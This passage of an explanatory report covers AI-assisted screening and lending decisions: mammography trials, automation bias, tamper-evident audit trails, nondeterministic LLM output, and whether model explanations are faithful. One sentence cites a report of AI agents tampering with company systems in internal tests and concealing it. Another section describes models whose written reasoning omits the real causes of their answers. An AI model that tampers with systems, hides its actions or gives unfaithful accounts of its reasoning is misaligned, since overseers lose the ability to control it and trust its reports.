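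Interval cancers are those that women discover between screening rounds or within two years of their last one. Their number is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it finds, because some of those would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. Even an 18 per cent increase would be within the 20 per cent limit that the researchers had set in advance. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Any cancers missed because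 of low AI scores were probably at least offset by gains elsewhere.

Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. Its benchmark was Skåne's double reading, in which the second radiologist can see the first one's answer. The advantage might be smaller against two readers who cannot see each other's answers.

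### A warning after the first reading

In Germany's national programme, two radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and 461,818 women, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI tags more than half of all scans as "normal" in the worklist. It also has what its makers call a safety net, an alert that appears if a radiologist clears a scan that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The alert marks the suspicious spot, and the radiologist must either stand by the decision or change it. If either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, it goes to a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

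The alert appears after the radiologist has formed a view of the scan, so it works like a second opinion from a checker who read the file separately. The radiologist sees the "normal" tag before reading the scan, as with MASAI's score. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI software, and those who did not use it did not see its results. In the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used it for 59 per cent of the women. Both used it for the rest, and so saw the same tag before they started.

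Radiologists saw 2,233 of the alerts and changed their minds 1,077 times in response, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway. Only follow-up will show whether any of the rejected alerts were for cancers.

The study estimates 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent, with slightly fewer recalls. Unlike MASAI, it did not assign women at random. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the AI group with easier scans. The researchers reweighted the data to make the groups comparable, and several other methods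 supported the result. However, the unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment.

### Automation bias among mammogram readers

In experiments, radiologists have followed wrong advice from AI. Sánchez's review, which covers an automation-bias experiment in mammography and an eye-tracking study of readers, concludes that accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez also warns that this evidence comes from single or limited studies, which cannot show how large or lasting the effect is in practice.

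MASAI's radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whose scans the AI had put in the riskiest group, even though their instructions leaned towards recall. They did not simply follow the AI's flags, but this is evidence only about false alarms. When a radiologist misses a cancer because the AI did not flag it, their readings match, so the error is not recorded as a disagreement. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist on a busy day who sees that the AI has marked nothing, signs the scan off quickly and misses a small mass.

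The German figures give a rough indication of such misses, because the AI also rated the scans of women in the comparison group, without showing anyone the result. Where the tag was hidden, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI considered normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Where at least one radiologist used the AI software, they found 20 among 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000. The lower rate would be expected if the tag made radiologists less watchful. However, they recalled women with such scans about as often in both groups, at 12 and 11 per 1,000, which doesn't suggest they had stopped looking. The counts are small, and different radiologists contributed different shares of them.

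Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert, but this doesn't establish that the tag made them read faster, because easy scans take less time anyway. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work through automation bias, which they think could reduce needless recalls.

The effect may also change as radiologists get used to the software. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's gain grew from 20 per cent in the interim analysis to 29 per cent partly because radiologists came to trust the AI as they saw its warnings confirmed. Greater trust helps when the AI is right but makes its misses harder to catch, which is why Lång and colleagues warn of over-reliance.

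### How much of the gain comes from separation

| Arrangement | Radiologists who read without seeing an AI result | Cancers found, compared with double reading | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one radiologist (ScreenTrustCAD) | One | 4 per cent more | Same women, no random assignment |
| AI as third reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Two | 8 per cent more | Same women, no random assignment |
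| AI as third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | Two | 9.5 per cent more | Same women, no random assignment |
| AI tags and alerts (Eisemann and colleagues) | One or none | 17.6 per cent more | Observed groups, adjusted |
| AI sorts scans (MASAI) | None | 29 per cent more | Randomised |

The arrangement with no radiologist independent of the AI has both the largest gain and the strongest evidence, which is the opposite of what we would expect if independent judgement mattered most. But besides what the radiologists could see, the rows also differ in screening programme, recall rate, benchmark and threshold, and they cover three different AI products. To measure the effect of hiding the AI's result, a trial would have to keep the software and thresholds the same and randomly vary only whether radiologists see the result before they read, which none of these studies did.

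Part of the gain is probably unrelated to dividing the work and may come from adding a better reader, as in Song's experiment with AI reviewers. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the AI found 102 of the 115 cancers and the average radiologist found 88. In Stockholm, the AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists.

The studies support particular workflows. In each, people kept the decision to recall, and radiologists could refer doubtful scans to a joint discussion. The organisers had tested the AI on mammograms beforehand and chosen its thresholds deliberately, and the programmes learn afterwards about many of the cancers they missed. A lender that pairs a loan officer with an AI system usually lacks such feedback, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The mammography results do not show that such a pair is a sound double check.

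Even another screening programme cannot reproduce a workflow just by copying its rules. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested what would happen if an AI system labelled a fixed share of scans as normal. The lowest-scoring half would include 0.4 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the lowest-scoring 90 per cent would include 7.1 per cent.

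Software updates also change how the AI scores scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version of one system gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for an older version. If a clinic adopted MASAI's rule that two radiologists read any scan scoring 10, and later updated its software, it would send different women to a second reader without having changed the rule.

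## Audit trails: what to record and how to protect it

An audit trail is a protected record, kept in time order, that lets someone who was not there find out what happened. For example, if a clinic updates its screening software and a second radiologist no longer reads some women's scans as a result, the clinic can find those women only if it recorded which version scored each scan. A lender likewise needs to know which version assessed an application if the applicant disputes a refusal months later, after the system has changed.

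### What an audit trail adds to a log

A log is a system's automatic list of technical events. In the loan case, it might show that the officer opened the file at 10:02, that the software called the AI model at 10:04 and that the officer clicked "refuse" at 10:06. An auditor could not tell from it that the file contained a letter from the applicant, or what the AI wrote for the officer. Logs supply much of the information for an audit trail, but engineers design them to keep software running.

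A model card is a provider's summary of a model's purpose, test results and known limits at the time of release, and is the same for every applicant. An explanation gives reasons for one recommendation, but they may not be the reasons the model produced it. The audit trail still includes the explanation as evidence of what the officer read. An audit is an examination that uses the trail. A lender can keep a full trail for years without anyone using it for an audit.

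Here, "audit trail" means a record of actions and approvals, the evidence available, what the AI did with it, what the reviewer saw and changed, and who owned the final decision. TechTarget, a trade publication, calls this a "decision trail" and uses "audit trail" for a list of actions and approvals. A list of approvals records too little for AI-supported decisions because the reviewer may have seen only the AI's summary of a file.

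### Recording changes and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for AI systems. In one hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the model was answering customers that day, which instructions it had and who had approved its release. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

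Their framework covers a model from the collection of its training data through selection, adaptation, testing and deployment to monitoring and incidents. At each stage, the organisation records technical facts, such as dataset versions or test results, and human decisions in a single sequence. The decisions include approvals, waivers (permitted exceptions to a normal control) and attestations (formal statements, for example that a licence allows a certain use). Each decision record includes the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

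Suppose the lender raises its ceiling from 25 to 30 per cent for a three-month sales campaign. A purely technical record would show only the new number. If the lender also kept a waiver beside it, showing which manager agreed to the change and when the change was due to end, an auditor could identify any loans made under the higher ceiling after that date.

The proposed system has three layers. Emitters, small pieces of code attached to the tools that an organisation already uses, send a structured record whenever something relevant happens. An append-only store accepts new records but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. An auditor's interface filters the records by model, dataset or deployment, puts them in order and checks for tampering. Because all the records share a format, software can also enforce rules about them. For instance, a bank could require a recorded approval before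 any deployment.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source audit-trail library. A few lines of code connect it to a popular tool for training models, another component records requests to a running model, and managers enter their approvals and reasons in a command-line form. The library shows that engineers can add an audit trail to existing software without rebuilding it, but not that the trail would settle a real complaint, since the sample record comes from the library's own example components. The researchers leave to future work how auditors would use such records and whether people behave differently when they know a trail exists.

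The prototype also records requests and responses mainly as fingerprints, short codes computed from the text, with at most a brief preview. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor in the loan case could not read the paragraph the officer had read. Even a complete trail shows only the order of events. If approvals of risky loans rise after an update, someone still has to work out whether the update caused the increase.

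### A full record of the refused loan

The framework mostly covers a model's history. To examine one refusal, an auditor also needs a record of that decision. The table shows an invented record for the loan case. In this example, the lending software hides the AI's recommendation until the officer has entered an initial view.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Case and times | Car loan 4471, opened 10:02, decided 10:06 | In what order did things happen? |
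| Versions and settings | Credit model 4.2, language model and its version, prompt 17, ceiling 25 per cent | Which other applicants did the same set-up assess? |
| Inputs | Income, savings and debts, eight months in job, two missed payments reported by the credit bureau | Was any of the data wrong, and who supplied it? |
| Sources retrieved | Credit file, lending policy version 9 | Did the system have the applicant's letter? |
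| Output and explanation as displayed | 35 per cent, "refuse", the full paragraph, and the officer's questions with the answers | What did the officer read? |
| Officer's view before seeing the output | Approve | Did the officer form an independent judgement? |
| Officer's view afterwards | Refuse | Did the recommendation change it? |
| Time spent and documents opened | Four minutes; application form opened, letter not opened | Did the officer check the paragraph against the file? |
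| Decision and reasons | Refuse, because of recent missed payments | What can the applicant dispute? |
| Approver | Releasing colleague's name; 20 seconds; saw the paragraph and the officer's decision | Did a second person judge the case? |

The auditor can use this record to trace the mistake. The credit bureau supplied another person's missed payments, and the AI system never retrieved the letter that disputed them. The officer had been inclined to approve but decided to refuse without opening the letter, and the colleague then released the refusal too quickly to have read the file. The bureau should correct its data, the AI system should be connected to the folder of scanned letters, and staff should have more time.

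The officer's first view is the field lenders are least likely to have. Without it, this refusal looks the same as one by an officer who doubted the applicant from the start. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for research funding that partly addresses this. The panel's decision goes into a separate record from the AI's scores, and members log any disagreements with those scores. But the panel sees the scores before deciding, so the record cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind.

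Some entries are weaker evidence than they look. A document can be open on the screen while the officer is away from the desk, and officers may type the reasons that sound most acceptable. Officers in a hurry might also enter "refuse" as their first view every time. An auditor could spot this by comparing first views across officers, and would also learn something about their workload.

The version field is easy to get wrong because providers often offer a name such as "latest" that always points to their newest model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that grade answers, used such a name and did not log which version responded in its main runs. The researchers could narrow down the version only because a separate study run the same day had logged it, and all 2,250 of that study's requests went to the same one. A lender investigating a complaint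 from last spring is unlikely to have a second log to check.

### Why the lender has to keep the answer

If the lender stores only the inputs, it may still be able to reproduce the estimate after a complaint by running the system again. A logistic regression with the same weights and the same facts about the applicant gives 35 per cent every time. But rerunning the system may not reproduce the paragraph, because a language model wrote it and can answer the same question differently each time.

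Part of the variation between a language model's answers to the same prompt is deliberate. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always pick the most probable word, but the text often still varies. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

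Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the company got 80 different answers when it sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

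That difference is harmless, but variation can also change the conclusion. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two services, on 70 requests to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Suzuki repeated each request five times a day on two days. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, the verdict changed on at least one request. One requirement was that the manufacturer test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements on each at every glucose level. In five attempts on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 once found this requirement met, once found it not met and three times could not determine the answer.

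The evidence the models cited varied even more than their verdicts. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests but cited different passages on 23. In the loan case, a rerun might again recommend refusal but cite the short time in the job instead of the missed payments. An auditor who saw only the rerun would look for the error in the wrong place.

When a system ranks people, small changes in scores can decide who gets through. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems score 572 CVs in seven identical runs. They then checked how often the five CVs with the best average score for each job fell outside the top five in a single run. On average, 18 per cent dropped out with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, partly because these models often gave tied scores. Only 2.9 per cent dropped out with JEV, a model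 that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text.

There is some disagreement about whether organisations should accept this. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, argue that banks need systems that always give the same output for the same input. In their tests on financial tasks at temperature zero, two small models always did so, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so only 12.5 per cent of the time. They recommend small models for regulated work. However, they tested only five models, and size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000 from a model with 235 billion parameters after changing the software so that the grouping of requests no longer affected the arithmetic.

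Suzuki also reproduced outputs exactly, using a full chain of software from reading scanned pages to writing the verdict. An organisation that can regenerate an old answer exactly can prove that its recorded set-up produces that answer. It can also rerun old cases after an update and list every answer that changed. Suzuki therefore regards stored outputs alone as weaker evidence. But exact reproduction required running an openly available model on known hardware with fixed settings. Moving to a different type of processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts. Providers of hosted models retire old versions on a few months' notice, while manufacturers must keep a medical device's documents for at least ten years.

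An audit trail should therefore at least store the model's output, and the ability to regenerate it is a useful addition. For the refused loan, the auditor most needs to know what the officer read at 10:04 that morning. Even a perfectly repeatable system can reproduce that text only if the lender kept every input and setting. Asking the model today why it recommended refusal would not help, because it would write a new explanation.

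### A chain of fingerprints

A stored record is useful only if nobody has changed it. Software can make changes visible with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The function is designed so that changing even one character gives an unrelated fingerprint, and so that nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

Fingerprinting each record separately would not reveal that someone had removed a record altogether. In a hash chain, each fingerprint therefore depends on the one before it. If *r* is a record, *h* its fingerprint and *H* the hash function, then

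$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

where the two bars mean that the software joins the record and the previous fingerprint into one text. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

This example uses four records from the loan case. After the applicant complains, someone changes the second record from "approve" to "refuse" to hide that the officer changed their mind after seeing the AI's recommendation. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

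| Record | Contents | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, officer opens file | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 10:04, officer's first view: approve (changed to "refuse") | 7c09 | 93fa |
| 3 | 10:04, system displays 35 per cent and recommends refusal | e2b6 | 0b7e |
| 4 | 10:06, officer refuses the loan | 15d8 | c840 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 93fa for record 2 but finds 7c09 in the store, so something is wrong. If the culprit has also replaced 7c09 with 93fa, record 2 passes the check, but record 3 fails because its stored fingerprint was computed from 7c09. If the culprit replaces that fingerprint too, the mismatch moves to record 4.

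In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a chain of this kind by editing a record, swapping two, deleting one and inserting a forged one, 500 times each. The check caught all 2,000 changes, as the mathematics implies it should. Recording an event took about 22 millionths of a second, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

An insider who can rewrite the whole store can escape this check. They change record 2, recompute every later fingerprint and save the values in the last column, so the four records again form a consistent chain. To catch this, the lender has to keep a copy of a fingerprint somewhere the insider can't reach. If an outside auditor received 15d8 at the end of the day, they can detect the change because the rewritten chain has c840 in its place. Each fingerprint covers every record before it, so the lender needs to send only the latest. Records added since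 the last fingerprint was sent remain exposed, which is a reason to send one often.

Deleting records from the end also leaves a consistent chain, because records 1 to 3 are valid without record 4. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can detect shortening by recomputing the chain, but the auditor also needs an outside reference. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that controls what AI assistants can see on a shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened chain and even an empty one. Lodging the number of records along with the fingerprint would reveal the loss.

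A crash can erase recent records, even when nobody has tampered with them, if the system shows its answer before the record has reached permanent storage. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for storage slows a system. A prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it recorded them without waiting, and about 240 when it waited for each record to be safely stored. Waiting also raised the typical delay to 16 milliseconds. This slowdown might be a problem for a service that answers millions of people, but a loan officer would not notice it.

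A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the officer telephones a colleague for advice, or the software fails to send a record, the remaining records still fit together. A chain also cannot make its contents true. This limit mattered in the British Post Office's Horizon affair, where faulty accounting software recorded shortfalls that did not exist. Nakrani's design assumes honest recording from the start, but the system under examination may itself threaten that assumption. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that some of its AI agents had tampered with company systems during internal tests and in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour.

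To find missing records, an auditor has to compare the trail with a list from another source. If the post room sent 412 refusal letters in March and the trail contains 409 refusals, three decisions went unrecorded. Accountants call this reconciliation, and it works only if different people keep the trail and the post room's list.

### Who should hold the record

The lending department should not hold the audit trail, because the trail is evidence about its own work. The administrators of the lending software should not hold it either, by the logic of NIST's rule on audit functions. A separate compliance team is a better choice. It can run a store where the lending software can add records but neither the software nor lending staff can alter anything. Internal audit should be able to read everything, but it would lose some independence if it also ran the store it inspects.

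Someone outside the lender should hold the latest fingerprint and the number of records. An external auditor or a timestamping service could do this without needing to see anyone's finances. Beshane's prototype also issues a signed receipt for each record, which the recipient can later use to demand the matching record. A lender could print something similar on its refusal letters. It could not then replace the underlying records without detection, because a forged history would have to match the copies held by thousands of applicants.

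Beshane states that signatures cannot stop a dishonest holder of the signing key from leaving out a record before anyone has received a fingerprint that covers it, or from showing different histories to different people. Those people will notice the different histories only if they or an independent witness compare them.

### Evidence that only the provider has

The lender can protect only the evidence it receives. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies' connections to AI services often log inputs and outputs but omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings and thresholds behind a particular result. Some of these may be known only to the provider, or to a cloud company or model developer further up the chain. The organisation that has to explain a decision may therefore lack the evidence to do so, as lenders that rely on SCHUFA's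 scores generally do.

Even a model's name and version may not be enough to identify what produced an answer. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 of the 70 requests when reached through Anthropic's own service, but on only one through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave steady verdicts within each day, but one or two changed overnight although the version name stayed the same. A useful record therefore also includes the service and the exact time. Suzuki could test the models only as a customer and does not say what caused these differences.

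Providers have some reason to withhold full records, which could expose trade secrets or other customers' data. As a compromise, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider keep the detailed record and give the lender a signed pointer to it, along with a few harmless facts such as the model's version and fingerprint. In a dispute, an authorised auditor can request the detailed record and check that it matches the pointer. Alternatively, several organisations could send their records to a ledger run by a neutral party.

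The grant-review design goes further by running the model in a sealed area of the processor. The hardware signs a fingerprint of each output before the output leaves that area. The design also lets a verifier confirm that the approved model and scoring rubric were used, without revealing either. This would address an applicant's suspicion that someone swapped the model, but it doesn't show whether the approved model is any good.

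The lender's contract has to require the provider to keep records and hand them over, because technology cannot enforce either. At a minimum, the lender needs the exact version of the AI system recorded with every answer, notice before an update, and access to the provider's records for as long as applicants can bring a complaint. A small lender may be unable to negotiate these terms if a large AI company offers the same contract to everyone. The lender can still store every prompt, document and answer that passes through its own systems, which is most of what the auditor in the loan case needed.

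### Sampling files and planting errors

An audit trail does nothing until someone reads it, and nobody can read every file. Auditors draw samples instead. Suppose that a certain fault, such as ignoring a letter from the applicant, affects 2 per cent of a lender's files. The chance that a random sample of *n* files contains none of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

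$$1 - 0.98^n \ge 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 files. The number barely depends on how many files the lender has, as long as it has many more than 149. It depends heavily on how rare the fault is, and a fault in 0.2 per cent of files would take a sample of about 1,500.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the fault on seeing it. An auditor who spots it only half the time needs to check 299 files for the same chance of finding it. Auditors may well miss it that often if they start with the AI's persuasive paragraph, as the officer did, or if the record leaves out the letter. A clean sample of 149 files suggests that the fault probably affects fewer than 2 per cent of files, but does not prove that it is absent.

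A good audit trail lets auditors choose which files to check. Suppose a fault affects 2 per cent of a lender's files, but can occur only where the applicant has sent a letter, which a fifth of applicants do. The fault then affects 10 per cent of the files with letters, and a random sample of 29 of those has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty file. Auditors might also pull every file where the officer switched from "approve" to "refuse" within a minute of seeing the recommendation. Selecting files this way finds problems quickly, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are overall, so the lender still needs a random sample of all files.

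Sampling is less likely to catch mistakes that leave no sign in the file. If the applicant had not sent a letter, the mixed-up credit record would have looked like any other. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the lender knows the right answer in advance. The lender takes an old file, inserts a known error, such as another person's missed payments with a letter disputing them, and adds the file to an officer's queue. The software must stop any real letter from going out.

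If officers catch the error in 20 of 50 planted files, that suggests a rate of 40 per cent, although with so few files the true rate could plausibly be between 28 and 54 per cent. The lender can plant both errors that the AI catches and errors that it misses, to find out whether officers do more than follow the AI. The exercise also tests the audit trail, because if a planted file passes through the office without leaving a record, real files may be doing the same.

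Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, give a further reason for using such cases. They point out that audit trails and sign-offs depend on reviewers who can still judge the work, and that this skill can fade as AI takes over the tasks through which people learned it. Reviewers need to see enough AI failures to stay in practice. An accurate system may fail too rarely for that, but planted failures can make up the difference. This is a reasonable expectation, but it is based on workshop discussions and still needs testing.

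### Privacy, storage and surveillance of staff

Storage is a small part of the cost. If the text of each decision takes 200 kilobytes and the lender makes 1,000 decisions on each of 250 working days, a year's records come to about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Scanned documents take more space. It costs more to pay staff to read the records and to keep the records readable and secure for years.

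A full trail also puts an applicant's income, debts, letters and bank statements in one place, which makes it attractive to thieves and curious staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible, restricting access and logging every inspection of the trail. Recording less conflicts with the auditor's need to see what the officer saw. For contested decisions about individuals, the lender has little choice but to keep the text, though it can limit who reads it.

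Beshane warns that replacing personal data with fingerprints gives little protection when a field has few possible values. If a record contains the fingerprint of the number of missed payments, anyone can compute the fingerprints of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a secret random value to the data before computing the fingerprint. Fingerprints are more useful for deletion. Nakrani's design can store a document's fingerprint in the chain and the document elsewhere, so the lender can delete an applicant's letter when the legal retention period ends without breaking the chain.

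The trail is also a detailed record of how employees work. Auditors need to see time spent, documents opened and changes of mind, but a manager could use the same data to rank officers by speed or question everyone who overrides the system. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. Surveillance can also make the logs less useful. Officers who expect trouble for slow files and overrides can protect themselves by leaving documents open in the background, pasting in stock reasons and entering whatever first view they expect the AI to take. The lender would then have a complete and untampered record, but the auditor would learn very little from it. The lender can reduce officers' temptation to do this by giving line managers only team averages and letting auditors see individual timings only when examining a particular case.

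## Explanations: what they tell a reviewer and how they sway one

The audit trail in the loan case keeps the paragraph the officer read before refusing the application. That paragraph could be a true account of how the recommendation arose, a plausible justification for it, or a pointer to evidence that someone can check. A single sentence, such as "The applicant missed two payments last year, according to the credit file", may be all three.

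When an explanation of a default estimate cites missed payments, an auditor can check the credit file to see whether the payments were missed. The auditor can then use knowledge of lending to judge whether missed payments are good grounds for expecting default. But to learn whether they raised the estimate, the auditor has to test the model.

### Stated reasons and real causes

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they led to the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should assume a language model's written reasoning is faithful. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, and they read like a record of how the model reached it.

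Researchers can test such steps by asking a question, then repeating it with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its steps don't mention the hint, they have left out a cause. In tests that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Other researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it added 36 and 59. It combined calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the model was asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying, and left out the lookup table.

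These are older models, and some evidence is more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though on only one kind of hint. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. That offers little reassurance in the loan case, because the language model writes its paragraph after the credit model has produced the estimate, so the estimate can't depend on the paragraph.

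Even some specialists treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and about 22 per cent relied on it in this way. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

### What a stored explanation can prove

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes crediting a model with only the strongest claim that its evidence supports. The paper covers language models that account for people's decisions, but the rule also suits audit trails. A lender that stores a system's written explanation for recommending refusal can claim that the system displayed this text to the officer at 10:04, but not that the system recommended refusal for the reasons in the text.

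The lender has to test the stronger claim before making it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a suitable method. The lender changes the factor given as decisive in the explanation, runs the system again, and checks whether the result changes as the explanation implies. In the loan case, removing the missed payments brings the estimate under the ceiling, so the recommendation changes. The lender could store that result beside the paragraph.

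The test confirms that the missed payments mattered, but the applicant's postcode might also have mattered without appearing in the paragraph. If a language model makes the recommendation itself, the lender has to run both versions several times, because the model can give different answers for the same file.

### The argument for explaining recommendations

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the AI reached its recommendation. The usual argument for explanations is that a reviewer reads them, can tell good reasons from bad ones, and acts on the difference. If any of these steps fails, the explanation may only make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

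Overall accuracy is a poor test of the argument. Let *p* be the share of files on which the AI is right, *A* the share of those on which the reviewer agrees with it, and *R* the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer corrects. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = pA + (1-p)R$$

Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 files. Without explanations, reviewers agree with 90 per cent of its correct recommendations and fix 60 per cent of its mistakes, so they get 855 + 30 = 885 files right. With explanations, they agree with 96 per cent and fix 30 per cent, so they get 912 + 15 = 927 right. Accuracy rises by about four percentage points, but reviewers fix 15 of the AI's 50 mistakes instead of 30. An organisation that keeps people in the process to catch mistakes should care mostly about the share of mistakes they fix.

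### Whether reviewers look behind the explanation

A reviewer who reads only the explanation can't notice what it omits. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and two evidence documents that participants could open with a click in the same window. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

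Among people who got no explanation, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got a written explanation. Some people evidently used the explanation in place of the evidence. But this did no measurable harm. People followed the AI's wrong verdicts 36 per cent of the time without an explanation and 39 per cent of the time with one that defended the verdict, a difference that could be chance.

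All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to other websites to see the evidence, they clicked 10 to 28 per cent of the time, so convenience probably matters a great deal. These participants also knew that their task was to judge the AI, and they had two documents to read, whereas a loan officer has four minutes to read a whole file.

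### Physicians and supporting citations

The most direct evidence on whether professionals can tell good support from bad comes from dermatology. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the sources' names and never told the physicians whether CORA was right.

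Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over the 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The results were less reassuring when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| Situation | Physician found at least one supporting passage | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77 per cent) | 17 of 50 (34 per cent) |
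| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35 per cent) | 23 of 25 (92 per cent) |

Physicians who thought the passages supported the advice were more than twice as likely to adopt it when it was correct, but they usually followed wrong advice too. They acted on their view of the evidence, which was mistaken whenever the advice was wrong, because no passage could have established a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians were misled by passages that covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question.

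Relying on citations was still sensible on average. When at least two of three physicians found support for an answer, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent otherwise. But relying on citations offers little protection against wrong answers that come with convincing sources.

The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The true rate of resistance could plausibly be 17 to 53 per cent with apparent support and 79 to 100 per cent without it. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Its cause is less clear, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to switch may have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, and none that simply thought again, so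 we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

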